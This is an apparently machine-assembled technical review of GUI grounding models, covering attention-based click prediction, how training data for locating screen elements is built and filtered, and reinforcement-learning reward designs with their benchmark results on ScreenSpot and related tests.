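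Wu and colleagues needed examples of good searches to teach the model to narrow down the screen, but most datasets list only elements and their boxes. They made the examples with an algorithm that splits each screen's elements into two groups. It tries every vertical and horizontal cut between neighbouring elements and chooses the one that gives the smallest total area for the two rectangles enclosing the groups. It then keeps the group with the target and repeats. After the algorithm removes redundant steps, an average training example narrows from 74 elements to 28, then 10, then the target.

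At each step, the loss requires every element still in the running to receive at least an equal share of the attention:

loss = Σₑ max(1/*n* − *m*ₑ, 0)

Here *n* is the number of remaining elements and *m*ₑ is the attention on element *e*. With four elements and attention of 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, the last two fall short of 0.25 by 0.05 and 0.15, so the loss is 0.20. A further KL term pulls the final map towards the target's centre. The click is the weighted average of the centres of the best patch and its eight neighbours.

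Wu and colleagues also ran the best-controlled test of output form available. They trained three models from Qwen2.5-VL-7B on the same 100,000 desktop samples, repeating each training run three times with different random seeds. One model writes coordinates as text, one makes a single attention map, and the third is ReLaViS. In the results below, MMBench-GUI-L2 covers desktop, phone and web screens, and UI-Vision covers desktop applications, many of which also appear in the training data. The two baseline figures for UI-Vision are calculated from the reported averages.

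| Test | Text coordinates | One attention map | ReLaViS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ScreenSpot-Pro | 46.3% | 53.2% | 56.3% |
| UI-Vision | about 33% | about 43% | 49.7% |
| MMBench-GUI-L2 | 78.7% | 80.2% | 81.1% |
| OSWorld-G, reworded instructions | 59.6% | 59.3% | 62.5% |
| ScreenSpot-V2 | 90.0% | 90.4% | 90.7% |
| Seconds per answer, ScreenSpot-Pro | 2.29 | 2.06 | 2.19 |
| Training time, hours | about 90 | about 69 | about 88 |

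Attention clearly beat text on ScreenSpot-Pro and UI-Vision, which have mostly small targets, and made little difference elsewhere. ReLaViS also beat text mainly on small targets. On UI-Vision, it led by 18.9 points on targets covering less than 0.09% of the screen (roughly 43 by 43 pixels at 1920 by 1080) but was slightly behind on the largest targets.

The advantage depends heavily on how the map becomes a click. When Wu and colleagues made ReLaViS click the centre of its best patch, its ScreenSpot-Pro score fell from 56.3% to 46.7%, about the same as the text model's. Averaging over a wider block of 25 patches gave 55.1%.

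The extra search steps add 3.1 points on ScreenSpot-Pro for 3.5% more computation. Most of that gain comes from the order of the search. With four steps, the model scored 54.0% when trained only on the final target and 53.5% when the first three training steps were shuffled. The number of steps also matters, as the model scored 54.8% with three steps and 55.1% with five. Replacing the first three maps with ones centred on the correct target raised accuracy by 2 to 13 points across the five tests, and using maps centred on the opposite side of the screen lowered it by 5 to 14 points, so the model uses its earlier steps.

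The patch grid still limits ReLaViS. When the target was a very small "Format painter" button, it narrowed the search to the right spot but clicked just outside the button. In OSWorld-G's fine-grained manipulation category, the text model scored 47.6%, the single attention map 38.4% and ReLaViS 40.4%. Text coordinates can express any position within a patch, which probably explains why the text model scored highest.

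### Output form, data and base model

In the matched test, the advantage of attention over text was about 7 points on ScreenSpot-Pro and close to zero on three of the other four benchmarks. The test covered one base model and one training set, but it was run with three different seeds, so the ScreenSpot-Pro gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

The base model can matter much more than the output form. Qwen3-VL-8B, a general model that writes coordinates as text, scores 52.7% on ScreenSpot-Pro without any further training. Its predecessor, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, scores 28.8% and reached 53.2% only with both attention output and training on 100,000 desktop samples. When trained on the same 45,000 samples, GUI-AIMA reached 43.4% with Qwen2.5-VL-3B as its base but only 19.9% with InternVL3.5-4B, a larger model that scored 18.1% before training.

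Training data can also matter more than the output form. GUI-Actor-7B, built on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, learned from 9.6 million elements, mostly on web pages, and scored 44.6%. The single-map model of Wu and colleagues has the same base and a similar attention head, but scored 53.2% with about a hundredth as many examples, all from desktop programs. Its centre-weighted labels and different click placement account for some of the gap. The effect of data is easier to isolate in GUI-AIMA, where 250,000 extra desktop instructions raised accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro's icons from 30.0% to 40.2% and left accuracy on text at 62%.

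## What data are these models trained on?

Each training example for a grounding model combines a screenshot, a description of one element and the element's location. People can make such examples by hand, but only slowly. Xie, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Computer-Use Grounding via User Interface Decomposition and Synthesis*, report that annotators spent about half an hour on each item of OSWorld-G, the test set released with their training data, JEDI. At that pace, JEDI's four million examples would have taken two million hours. Most training examples therefore come from programs that read labels from web pages or generate whole screens.

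The table lists six of these collections. Gou, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced the grounding model UGround in *Navigating the Digital World as Humans Do*.

| Training data | Images | Labels | Main sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| CogAgent's CCS400K | 400,000 | 140 million question-answer pairs | Web pages |
| SeeClick | About 400,000 | About 3 million elements | Web pages, Android datasets |
| OmniParser's detector | 67,000 | Boxes without names | Web pages |
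| UGround | 1.3 million | 10 million elements | Web pages, Android datasets |
| ShowUI, grounding part | 119,000 | 1.6 million elements | Web pages, Android and desktop datasets |
| JEDI | Under 600,000 | 4 million question-answer pairs | Icon files, rendered code, design files, screenshots |

### Reading labels from a web page

A browser has to work out where every element goes before it can draw a page, and the DOM contains text or a description for many of them. A program can collect both in four steps:

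1. It opens the page through a browser automation library such as Playwright and takes a screenshot.
2. It goes through the DOM and discards elements that are not visible.
3. It reads the position and size of each remaining element.
4. It pairs each box with a name, such as the element's text or the label that the developer wrote for screen readers.

Suppose a screenshot of a shop's page is 1920 by 1080 pixels and shows a heart-shaped button labelled "Add to favourites" for screen readers. The button's box runs from (1200, 340) to (1240, 380). The training example has the screenshot and the words "Add to favourites" as input, and the answer is the centre of the box, (1220, 360), or (635, 333) on a scale of 0 to 1000. The example can also be reversed, so that the model receives the location and has to produce the name.

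Hong and colleagues built CCS400K this way for CogAgent. They took addresses from Common Crawl, a public archive of the web, and rendered 400,000 pages at randomly chosen common screen sizes. The dataset has 140 million pairs, about 350 per page, which identify elements by HTML code instead of ordinary words. In some pairs, the model receives an element's code and writes its box. In others, it receives an area of the screen and writes the code. Few people would ask for a button by its HTML, which may partly explain why CogAgent located under 30% of ScreenSpot's icons despite training on so much data.

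For SeeClick, Cheng and colleagues used about 300,000 Common Crawl pages and described elements by their visible text or their "title" attribute. The "title" attribute is the text that pops up when the pointer rests on an element, and it gives names to some icons. The final mix had about 433,000 web samples, 420,000 phone samples and 145,000 samples about ordinary pictures, which were included to preserve the model's other abilities. Samples with a point as the answer outnumber those with a box by five to one, because points worked slightly better in early tests.

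OmniParser's detector only draws boxes around screen elements, so its training data doesn't need to name them. Lu and colleagues built its set of 67,000 labelled screenshots from a sample of 100,000 popular web addresses. A separate captioning model, trained on about 7,000 icon descriptions, names the elements.

### What goes wrong

Some closed menus and covered buttons get past the visibility check, which trains the model to point at places where the described element can't be seen. For 408,000 of UGround's examples, Gou and colleagues had GPT-4o check each element before describing it. They marked the element with a red box and a red arrow because GPT-4o often invented details when given only the box. GPT-4o's check removed a small number of covered elements and crawling errors.

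Boxes can also be misplaced or far larger than the element they should enclose. Xie and colleagues found such errors in the web data from SeeClick and OS-Atlas, another grounding model. They ran UI-TARS-72B, a strong grounding model from ByteDance, on these examples and kept those where its answer roughly agreed with the label. This filter removes bad labels, but it also removes correct labels on elements that UI-TARS can't find, the examples a new model could learn most from.

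Lin and colleagues found that about 40% of web elements are plain text, which VLMs can already read. Of the web elements Gou and colleagues collected, 69% are links, 15% are images and only 7% are buttons. A few labels also recur often, such as "Next", which appeared 13,000 times, so Gou and colleagues capped each frequent label at 1,000 examples. They also dropped text elements with the same wording as another element on the same page, because the description would fit both.

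The most serious gap is desktop software, which usually has no DOM to read. UGround's data contains no desktop screenshots, yet it hit 63.6% of the desktop icons in ScreenSpot, more than twice SeeClick's share, so a model can transfer much of what it learns from the web to the desktop. Its remaining errors were often on icons that web pages don't teach because they are specific to one program, such as the two cartoon people for the contact list in Microsoft Outlook.

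### Writing descriptions that people would use

The names that come with an interface are often short and technical. Lin and colleagues took 100 desktop screenshots with 2,000 labelled elements from OmniAct, an existing dataset, where the label of one button in the chat program WeChat is "expand_profile". They drew a red box around each element, gave GPT-4o the screenshot and the original name, and asked for up to three descriptions of no more than 15 words each. For the WeChat button, GPT-4o's descriptions amounted to:

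- Appearance: a grey button with rounded corners and a picture of a person
- Position: the top left of the chat area
- Intention: open the contact's full profile

The three rewritten instructions refer to the same button but describe it by its appearance, its surroundings or its purpose, so the model is trained to find it from each kind of description. Rewriting increased the number of examples from 2,000 to 8,000.

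Gou and colleagues needed descriptions for nine million web elements and used cheaper tools. If text recognition software finds that an element just displays its HTML text, that text serves as the description. Otherwise, LLaVA-NeXT-13B, an open VLM, describes a small crop of the element, and a language model, Llama-3-8B, shortens the result. Hand-written rules add positions, such as "under section A" or "between" two neighbours. The program picks neighbours at random from those within 500 pixels, because always using the closest one worked less well.

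Adding the positions raised accuracy on ScreenSpot from 64.9% to 68.8% with the same number of elements. The gain is larger than one might expect, since ScreenSpot's instructions mostly describe what an element does. Gou and colleagues suggest that positions make the model pay more attention to how elements are arranged. The gain shrank to 0.9 points when GPT-4o first rewrote the test instructions in more detail, as a planner would in an agent.

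The clearest evidence that this work helps is from Gou and colleagues. They trained Qwen-VL, which is also SeeClick's base model, on their web data alone. The resulting model beat SeeClick by 10.1 points on the rewritten version of ScreenSpot, even though SeeClick was also trained on phone data.

### ShowUI's small, selected mix

ShowUI's 256,000 training samples come from five sources. For grounding, Lin and colleagues collected 22,000 web screenshots and added 97,000 Android screenshots from a public dataset called AMEX and 100 desktop screenshots. The other 137,000 samples are recorded web tasks and phone tasks from GUIAct, another public dataset. They also trained the model on each grounding source separately and tested it on the ScreenSpot benchmark.

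| Training data | Screenshots | Elements | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SeeClick's web data | 270,000 | 3.0 million | 65.5% |
| ShowUI's web data, all elements | 22,000 | 926,000 | 66.6% |
| ShowUI's web data, plain text removed | 22,000 | 576,000 | 69.0% |
| Android (AMEX) | 97,000 | 1.06 million | 70.0% |
| Desktop, original names | 100 | 2,000 | 68.7% |
| Desktop, with rewritten descriptions | 100 | 8,000 | 70.9% |
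| Web, Android and desktop together | 119,000 | 1.6 million | 71.2% |
| The same, balanced | 119,000 | 1.6 million | 74.9% |

The filtered web data beat SeeClick's by 3.5 points with a twelfth of the screenshots. The 100 desktop screenshots nearly matched the filtered web data with their original names, and did better than any other single source with rewritten descriptions. Rewriting helped mainly with icons, raising accuracy by 7.0 points on phones, 5.8 on desktops and 4.4 on the web. Differences of a point or two in the table could be due to chance, because ScreenSpot has only about 1,270 items.

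Combining the three sources barely improved the average score until Lin and colleagues sampled each source equally often. With plain random sampling, about one draw in 1,200 would be a desktop screenshot. Balanced sampling increased that share to about a third, and the average score rose by 3.7 points. Phone and web accuracy did not fall despite the repeated desktop screenshots. Adding the recorded tasks then raised the score only from 74.9% to 75.1%.

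Training on 100 screenshots seems unlikely to teach a model what icons mean. The 9.3% reported for the base model, Qwen2-VL-2B, probably understates what it could already do, so the training may mostly have taught it how to write the answer. If so, the table shows which data best brings out an existing ability, and a model without that ability would probably need far more examples.

### JEDI: making the missing data

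Xie and colleagues built JEDI to cover what web pages leave out. They divided interfaces into three levels and collected data for each.

For icons, they gathered image files from GitHub projects and popular websites, and extracted more from the program files of Windows, macOS and desktop applications such as Photoshop. Language models then wrote descriptions of the icons.

Components are working controls such as sliders, tabs and date pickers. Xie and colleagues started with example code from web development libraries such as Material UI. A language model adapted the code to a specific purpose, such as a slider that controls an air conditioner. A browser then rendered it, which gave the exact positions of the controls. Actions such as clicking a spreadsheet cell or resizing a text box on a slide are rare in these libraries, so the group added real web pages and documents and read the positions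 from the files.

Layouts are whole screens. Many came from templates on Figma, a design platform where designers have already given each element a box and a type. The rest were screenshots from agents' runs in two test environments, OSWorld and Windows Agent Arena, with boxes detected by OmniParser V2.

The headline figure of four million counts questions and answers, and a few screenshots supply most of them:

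| Part of JEDI | Images | Question-answer pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Icons | Up to 470,000 | 454,000 |
| Components | 89,000 | 1.23 million |
| Layouts | About 8,000 | 2.32 million |

Each layout screenshot yields nearly 290 pairs, so 58% of the dataset comes from about 8,000 screens. Some of these screens come from OSWorld, as do the screenshots in OSWorld-G. JEDI models may therefore have an advantage on that test from training on the same programs and desktop.

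Training on the full mix raised Qwen2.5-VL-3B's score on ScreenSpot-Pro from 25.9% to 36.1%, and from 6.6% to 13.7% on the benchmark's icons. JEDI may not account for the whole gain, because the mix also contained earlier public datasets and about 1.4 million in-house images, collected by software that recorded workers' screens and actions as they used computers.

To teach models to refuse impossible requests, such as opening Firefox when no Firefox icon is on the screen, Xie and colleagues paired instructions with unrelated screenshots. This produced over 2.6 million examples, of which they used a random 5%. The training hardly worked, and JEDI-7B correctly handled only 4 of the 54 impossible requests in OSWorld-G. Random mismatches are probably too easy to spot, since a planner's real mistakes usually involve elements that would be plausible on that screen.

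### More pages or more kinds of screen?

Gou and colleagues found that UGround kept improving as they added web screenshots, but more slowly after the first 100,000. The later data mainly helped with rarer elements, such as radio buttons and very small text. Xie and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B on 10%, 20%, 50% and 100% of JEDI for the same number of steps, and performance did not level off. It improved more steadily when they added more of all three kinds of data than when they added more of only one, such as components.

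The two experiments used different models and tests, but their results are consistent. Another 100,000 web pages mostly add more of the same links and buttons, whereas a new kind of source adds elements the model has rarely seen. UGround's data shows the same effect. On the rewritten version of ScreenSpot, the model scored 76.9% when trained on the main web set alone, 73.4% on the smaller supplementary sets alone, and 81.4% on all of them together.

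### POINTS-GUI-G: starting with little ability

Most recent projects start from a model that already locates elements well, such as Qwen3-VL. In *POINTS-GUI-G* (February 2026), a team at WeChat AI instead started from its own general model, POINTS-1.5, which had almost no grounding ability. The team replaced the language model in POINTS-1.5 with Qwen3-8B and prepared the data in three steps.

The team first put 13 public datasets into one format. Some positions were in pixels and others in fractions, and the questions were worded in many ways, so the team converted every position to a fraction from 0 to 1 and reduced the tasks to two, predicting an element's box and predicting its centre point. Training could then focus on finding elements rather than handling different formats.

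The next step removed bad labels. OmniParser V2 drew boxes on each screenshot, and the team calculated how much of the labelled box *B* those detected boxes *D*ᵢ cover:

*S* = Σᵢ area(*B* ∩ *D*ᵢ) / area(*B*)

The team keeps an example only if *S* reaches a set threshold. If the label is a point, they first expand it into a small square. If the label for the 80 by 32 pixel Save button sits 60 pixels too far to the right, mostly over empty space, only a strip of 20 by 32 pixels overlaps the detected button. Then *S* = 640 / 2,560 = 0.25, and a threshold of 0.5 would remove the example.

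The filter checks a box's position but not its description, so a box around the Print button described as "Save" would pass. A loose box around a full toolbar could also pass, because detected buttons would cover most of it. If OmniParser misses a small icon, the filter discards a correct label for that icon.

The last step made the data harder. The team scored each screen's complexity with a measure it calls layout entropy:

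*E* = *N*^*a* × (*b* *H*₁ + *c* *H*₂)

*N* is the number of elements, and *a*, *b* and *c* are weights. *H*₂ measures how widely the elements spread over a grid. It equals −Σ *p*ₖ log *p*ₖ, where *p*ₖ is the share of elements in cell *k*. Four elements in one cell give 0, and four elements in four different cells give log 4 = 1.39. *H*₁ is calculated the same way along lines at several angles. A neat column scores low on *H*₁ because all its elements share one horizontal position. The team sorted the screens into easy, medium and hard, and filtered out simple ones, including those with very large targets.

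The team also made new screens by having Claude write HTML imitations of professional programs with many small controls, such as the code editor VS Code, and rendering them at sizes like 1920 by 2560 pixels. Other images stack several application windows on a desktop background, so that some elements are partly covered, which is rare in screenshots of single web pages.

The finished 8-billion-parameter model hit 95.7% of the targets in ScreenSpot-V2 and 59.9% in ScreenSpot-Pro. These scores were only partly due to the data. The team also trained the vision encoder, which it had kept fixed in earlier models, and brought the image sizes in training and testing closer together, which alone added over 10 points on ScreenSpot-Pro. A final stage of reinforcement learning raised the scores further. The paper measures the effect of the data changes only as a group, so the separate effects of the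 filter and the synthetic screens are unknown.

### The data behind closed models

In 2025, Xie and colleagues listed both the model and the training data of OpenAI's computer-use agent, Operator, as unpublished. They also listed the training data of UI-TARS as unpublished, although anyone can download that model. Without the data, outsiders can't tell whether such a system does better because of its examples or its size. They also can't check whether the training set included screens from a public test, or close copies of them.

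Test scores give only rough hints about training data. On ScreenSpot-V2, Operator hit 90.2% of desktop text targets and 92.8% of web text targets but only 47.3% of phone text targets, while Qwen2.5-VL-3B hit 93.4% of the phone text targets without special training. Operator's scores would fit a model trained mostly on computer screens, but they could also come from the test set-up, for example from how tall phone screenshots were resized.

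Closed models also helped produce the open data. GPT-4o wrote descriptions for OmniParser, UGround and ShowUI, GPT-4o and Claude wrote them for JEDI, and Claude wrote the code for some of the screens in POINTS-GUI-G. If one of these models describes an icon incorrectly, the error can become a training label for several open models.

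## How does reinforcement learning make clicks more accurate?

Supervised fine-tuning teaches a model to write one particular answer, usually the centre of the target, but a click anywhere on the target would work. On a 0-to-1000 scale, the Save button from the earlier sections covers horizontal positions 782 to 822 and vertical positions 834 to 862, which makes 41 × 29 = 1,189 correct answers. Fine-tuning raises the probability of the centre, (802, 848), and lowers the probability of all the others, including (800, 850). *GTA1* (Savarese, Xiong and Li, 2025) attributes the poor results of fine-tuned models on crowded, high-resolution screens to this mismatch.

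In reinforcement learning, the model writes its own answers, a program checks whether each click lands inside the target's box, and training makes the successful answers more likely.

### Comparing eight clicks

Most grounding projects use Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a method that the Chinese AI company DeepSeek developed for training language models on mathematics. For each screenshot and instruction, a training step works like this:

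1. The model writes several answers, usually eight, with some randomness so that they differ.
2. A program scores each answer. The simplest score is the hit reward, which is 1 if the click lands inside the box and 0 if it doesn't.
3. The program turns each score *r*ₙ into an advantage, which measures how much better that answer did than the group's average: *A*ₙ = (*r*ₙ − mean) / standard deviation.
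4. Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of those with a negative one.

Suppose two of eight clicks hit the Save button. The mean score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75) = 0.433. Each hit gets an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73, and each miss gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58. Both hits get the same advantage even if one is at the button's centre and the other is near its edge.

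Rare outcomes get larger advantages, positive or negative. If only one of eight clicks hits, its advantage is +2.65. If seven hit, each gets just +0.38, and the one miss gets −2.65.

GRPO also limits how far one group can move the model. Let *ρ* be an answer's new probability divided by its probability when the model wrote it. Training maximises the average of

min(*ρA*, clip(*ρ*, 1 − *ε*, 1 + *ε*) × *A*)

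where clip keeps *ρ* within the given range. GTA1 uses *ε* = 0.2. A hit that started with a probability of 0.10 therefore gets no further push once it reaches 0.12, and a miss that started at 0.10 gets none once it falls to 0.08.

If all eight clicks miss, every score equals the mean, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. The same happens if all eight hit. Losing the easy examples matters little, and many projects remove them in advance, as *POINTS-GUI-G* did by keeping only tasks with a pass rate between 0% and 75%. The examples the model always gets wrong are a bigger problem, because they contain what it most needs to learn.

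GRPO also relies on correct boxes. Savarese and colleagues used OmniParser to filter out misplaced ones, much as *POINTS-GUI-G* did. Some wrong labels may do little harm, though. *Right Click, Wrong Box* (2026) compared the hit reward with a reward for what the click does in the application, and concluded that wrong boxes act as noise that averages out during training.

### GUI-G2: partial credit for near misses

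Like click accuracy, the hit reward gives no credit for a near miss. In *GUI-G2*, Tang, Gu and colleagues (2026) replaced it with a score that falls gradually with distance from the element's centre. They took the idea from the AITW recordings, where people's taps cluster around an element's centre in a roughly Gaussian (bell-shaped) pattern.

GUI-G2 predicts a box and clicks its centre. If that centre is Δ*x* and Δ*y* pixels from the target's centre, the point reward is

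*R*_point = exp(−½ [(Δ*x* / *σ*ₓ)² + (Δ*y* / *σ*ᵧ)²])

The widths *σ*ₓ and *σ*ᵧ are half the target's width and height, so large elements tolerate larger errors. For the 80 by 32 pixel Save button, they are 40 and 16 pixels:

| Position of the click | Hit reward | Gaussian point reward |
|---|---|---|
| Centre of the button | 1 | 1.00 |
| Middle of the right edge | 1 | 0.61 |
| Corner of the button | 1 | 0.37 |
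| 10 pixels beyond the right edge | 0 | 0.46 |
| 160 pixels beyond the right edge | 0 | 0.000004 |

If one of eight clicks lands 10 pixels outside the target and the other seven land on the far side of the screen, the hit reward is zero for all eight, so the model learns nothing from them. With the Gaussian reward, the near miss gets an advantage of +2.65 and the others get −0.38. These are the same values as if the near miss had been the group's only hit, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the smaller reward.

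GUI-G2 adds a coverage reward for predicting a box of the right size in the right place. It treats both boxes as Gaussians and measures their overlap:

*R*_coverage = exp(−⅛ *d*ᵀ Σ⁻¹ *d* − ½ ln(det Σ / √(det Σₚ det Σₜ)))

Here *d* is the offset between the two centres, Σₚ and Σₜ are diagonal matrices that hold the squared widths for the predicted and true boxes, and Σ is their average. In the near miss above, the predicted box is the right size but 50 pixels too far right, so the second term is zero and this part of the reward is exp(−⅛ × (50 / 40)²) = 0.82. A centred box twice as wide and twice as high gets 0.80. The total reward is the sum of both parts, so the near miss gets 0.46 + 0.82 = 1.28 out of a possible 2.

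A Gaussian reward can score a near miss higher than a valid click in the button's corner, so it brings back some of the bias toward the centre that fine-tuning produces. It also gives almost no credit to a click on the wrong icon elsewhere on the screen.

Tang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B on about 100,000 examples and tested variants of the reward on ScreenSpot-V2:

| Reward | Accuracy |
|---|---|
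| Point and coverage | 93.3% |
| Point only | 92.1% |
| Coverage only | 90.2% |
| Gaussian inside the box, zero outside | 88.4% |
| Same Gaussian width for every element | 87.8% |
| Hit reward | 87.4% |

The gap between the top and bottom rows probably overstates the benefit. The hit-reward model did worse than Qwen2.5-VL-7B did before any training (88.8%). Another group, described below, reached 92.5% with a hit reward and the same base model. The paper also lists a Gaussian width of half the element's size twice, once with 93.3% and once with 91.4%. Either one label is wrong or repeated runs can differ by about two points.

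Other evidence for graded rewards is favourable but limited. *GUICrafter* (2026) found that a Gaussian reward worked better than a yes-or-no reward on phone tasks, improving grounding accuracy by 2.3% in one test. Its comparison was looser, since its yes-or-no reward accepted a click on any interactive element. *WinDOM* (2026) uses a Gaussian reward for the opposite problem, where most clicks in a group hit the target, because this reward still separates central clicks from those near the edge. The plain hit reward remains common, for example in *BiGrounder* (November 2026).

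### InfiGUI-G1: several guesses per attempt

A gradual reward helps a model that aims at the right element and misses slightly, but it does little for one that confidently clicks the wrong element. *InfiGUI-G1* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example "Use the camera to search for an object", on a screen with icons for both Camera and Google Lens. A model that doesn't know what Google Lens does may choose Camera in all eight samples, so it never gets a reward for choosing Google Lens, the right answer.

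Their method asks the model for a list of candidate points in each attempt. If the list has *N* points and the first correct one is in position *k*, the reward is

1 / √(*N* × *k*) if any point hits, and −1 / *N* if none does

A single correct point scores 1, and a list of three with the correct point second scores 1 / √6 = 0.41. A single wrong point scores −1, but three wrong points score only −0.33. The model therefore scores higher by giving fewer points when it is right and more points when it is wrong.

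The model can learn even when every attempt fails. Suppose four attempts each propose one wrong point and four each propose three wrong points, and the longer lists score higher. Liu and colleagues use REINFORCE Leave-One-Out (RLOO), which compares each score with the average of the other seven and doesn't divide by the standard deviation. The longer lists get an advantage of +0.38 and the shorter ones −0.38, so the model learns to propose more points on that kind of task, which raises its chance of finding the right one.

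A model could exploit this by outputting a long row of points across the screen, so an attempt scores −1 if its points lie roughly on a line. Without that penalty, the 7-billion-parameter model output 8.2 points per task on ScreenSpot-Pro, and its accuracy was 37.0% instead of 51.9%. The position *k* matters because accuracy counts only the first point on the list. Removing *k* from the formula lowered accuracy to 44.0%.

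Liu and colleagues also trained a model on the same data with an ordinary reward for one answer. On the ScreenSpot-Pro tasks that the base model had missed in all 16 tries, that model solved 10.8% and InfiGUI-G1 solved 17.4%. This is a relative gain of 61%, but the 6.6-point difference is only slightly larger than the 5.8-point gain on tasks the base model sometimes solved.

### GroundGUI: a teacher with the answer

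*GroundGUI* (Xie, Tian and colleagues, 2026) keeps the hit reward but adds a training stage before it. A frozen copy of the fine-tuned model, the teacher, receives the screenshot with the correct box highlighted, along with the target's name and coordinates. The model being trained, the student, gets only the ordinary screenshot and instruction.

The student model writes an answer, and at each token the loss compares the probabilities that the student and the teacher model give to every possible next token. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's, so even an answer that misses the target completely produces a correction. The loss also weights the digits of a coordinate by their place. In "802", the "8" counts three times as much as the "2", because a wrong first digit moves the click much further.

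The second stage is reinforcement learning with the hit reward and RLOO. By then the model hits more of the hard targets, so fewer groups consist entirely of misses. The finished model, based on Qwen3-VL-8B, scored 95.2% on ScreenSpot-V2 and 63.9% on ScreenSpot-Pro, although a large new fine-tuning dataset also contributed to those results.

### How much accuracy improves

The table shows accuracy before and after reinforcement learning. The hit-reward model is Liu and colleagues' comparison model.

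| Model | Starting model | Training examples | ScreenSpot-V2 | ScreenSpot-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GUI-G2-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | About 100,000 | 88.8% → 93.3% | 26.8% → 47.5% |
| Hit reward only, 7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | About 44,000 | 88.8% → 92.5% | 26.8% → 47.6% |
| InfiGUI-G1-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | About 44,000 | 88.8% → 93.5% | 26.8% → 51.9% |
| GTA1-32B | OpenCUA-32B | About 70,000 | 93.4% → 95.2% | 55.3% → 63.6% |

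The first three rows don't show how much reinforcement learning improves on fine-tuning, because Qwen2.5-VL-7B is a general model and any training on interfaces would have helped it. GTA1-32B is a better test because it started from OpenCUA-32B, which was already trained to operate computers, and it still gained 8.3 points on ScreenSpot-Pro. GTA1-7B started from UI-TARS-1.5-7B, which was also already trained on interfaces, and rose from 89.7% to 92.4% on ScreenSpot-V2.

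A comparison of models built on Qwen2.5-VL-3B suggests that reinforcement learning needs far fewer examples. JEDI-3B, the fine-tuned model from the previous section, trained on four million question-answer pairs and scored 88.6% on ScreenSpot-V2 and 36.1% on ScreenSpot-Pro. Liu and colleagues' hit-reward model trained on about 44,000 examples and scored 90.1% and 39.8%, and InfiGUI-G1-3B scored 91.1% and 45.2%. The datasets differ, and Liu and colleagues removed the easy examples from theirs, so the method may not explain the whole gap.

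The gain can be small when the starting model is already strong. In *AdaZoom-GUI*, Pei, Li and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-VL-4B with GRPO, rewarding both clicks that hit the target and well-placed boxes. The model's ScreenSpot-Pro score rose only from 59.5% to 61.6%.

The improvement depends on a meaningful reward. The longer version of *GUI-G2* (2025) reports that training with random rewards, which can improve language models in some other areas, lowered accuracy on ScreenSpot-V2 by 2.7 to 4.1 points over 3,000 steps. In the same paper, the trained GUI-G2 model made 82 errors on that benchmark, 63 of them on icons, so icons remain the main weakness even after reinforcement learning.

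### Does it help to reason in writing first?

Models trained with GRPO on mathematics write out their reasoning before they answer, and many early grounding projects copied this. The model had to write a passage of reasoning, then the coordinates, and earned an extra reward for using the right format. Savarese and colleagues tested whether that was necessary, along with an extra reward for predicting the target's box, by training four versions of GTA1-7B:

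| Rewards | ScreenSpot-Pro | ScreenSpot-V2 | OSWorld-G |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hit only | 50.1% | 92.4% | 67.7% |
| Hit, with written reasoning | 46.9% | 93.2% | 67.0% |
| Hit and box overlap | 42.2% | 89.2% | 59.2% |
| All three | 44.5% | 89.3% | 59.9% |

Reasoning lowered accuracy on ScreenSpot-Pro by 3.2 points and made little difference elsewhere. The versions with and without reasoning often succeeded on different examples, which Savarese and colleagues attribute to unstable training. The box reward lowered accuracy more, although GUI-G2 improved with its own, smoother box reward.

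Reasoning hurt accuracy more clearly in the GUI-G2 experiment. The model scored 88.7% on ScreenSpot-V2 when it reasoned first and 93.3% when it answered directly, and the reasoning version wrote 130 tokens per answer instead of 16. The paper suggests that the extra text competes with the image for the model's attention, but it doesn't test that explanation.

InfiGUI-G1, however, writes out its reasoning before every answer, and at 7 billion parameters it scored higher on ScreenSpot-Pro than GTA1 or GUI-G2. Liu and colleagues didn't train a version without reasoning, so this result shows only that a model can score well while reasoning first.

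The type of instruction seems to explain part of the disagreement. *GUI-Perturbed* (2026) tested three models with direct instructions, which describe the target itself, and relational ones, which locate it by reference to another element. Reasoning hurt performance on direct instructions, but on relational ones it helped two models and hurt the third. A direct instruction often leaves little to work out, so extra text only adds chances for error.

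Reasoning also helped when the model had to keep track of a longer task. Savarese and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on recorded Android tasks, with and without reasoning. The two versions located elements about equally well, but reasoning raised the share of completed tasks from 39% to 44% on AndroidWorld, a test with live Android apps. In AndroidWorld, the model receives the overall goal and its past actions, so it has to plan as well as find the element.

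A different model can also do the reasoning. Pei and colleagues had Qwen3.5-397B, a much larger model, rewrite each instruction before their small model located the target. The large model might turn "launch a new file explorer" into "click on the 'New Window' option", and it could add the element's appearance and position. This raised the small model's score on ScreenSpot-Pro from 61.6% to 69.7%, above the 65.6% that the large model scored by itself. Rewriting helped because it specified which element to click, so the small model only had to find it.

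Reasoning in words can't recover detail that the model missed in the screenshot. *LookAgain* (2026) says reasoning methods have substantially improved accuracy, but notes that text written before the coordinate adds no new visual evidence. Some newer projects therefore reward the model for looking more closely. *GUI-C2* (2026), for instance, gives an extra reward when a refined click improves on the model's earlier ones, and other projects train models to use zoom tools.

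## When does zooming in on part of the screen help?

Grounding models do worse as the target takes up less of the screenshot. *ScreenSpot-Pro* (Li, Meng and colleagues, 2025) plotted accuracy against target size for SeeClick, UGround, Qwen2-VL and OS-Atlas, and all four became less accurate as the targets shrank. The average target covers 2.01% of the image in ScreenSpot but only 0.07% in ScreenSpot-Pro, the paper's benchmark of professional software. The best model tested on it, OS-Atlas-7B, hit 18.9% of the targets.

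An agent can enlarge a small target without any training by cropping the screenshot and running the model again on the crop.

### What a crop changes

Shrinking a 3840 by 2160 screenshot to 1344 by 756 pixels, 0.35 times its original width and height, reduces a 20-pixel-square icon to 7 pixels square. The icon then covers a sixteenth of the area of one 28-pixel-square visual token. If the model's answer is off by half a token, or 14 pixels in the smaller image, the click lands 40 pixels from the icon's centre on the real screen and misses the icon, whose edges are only 10 pixels from its centre.

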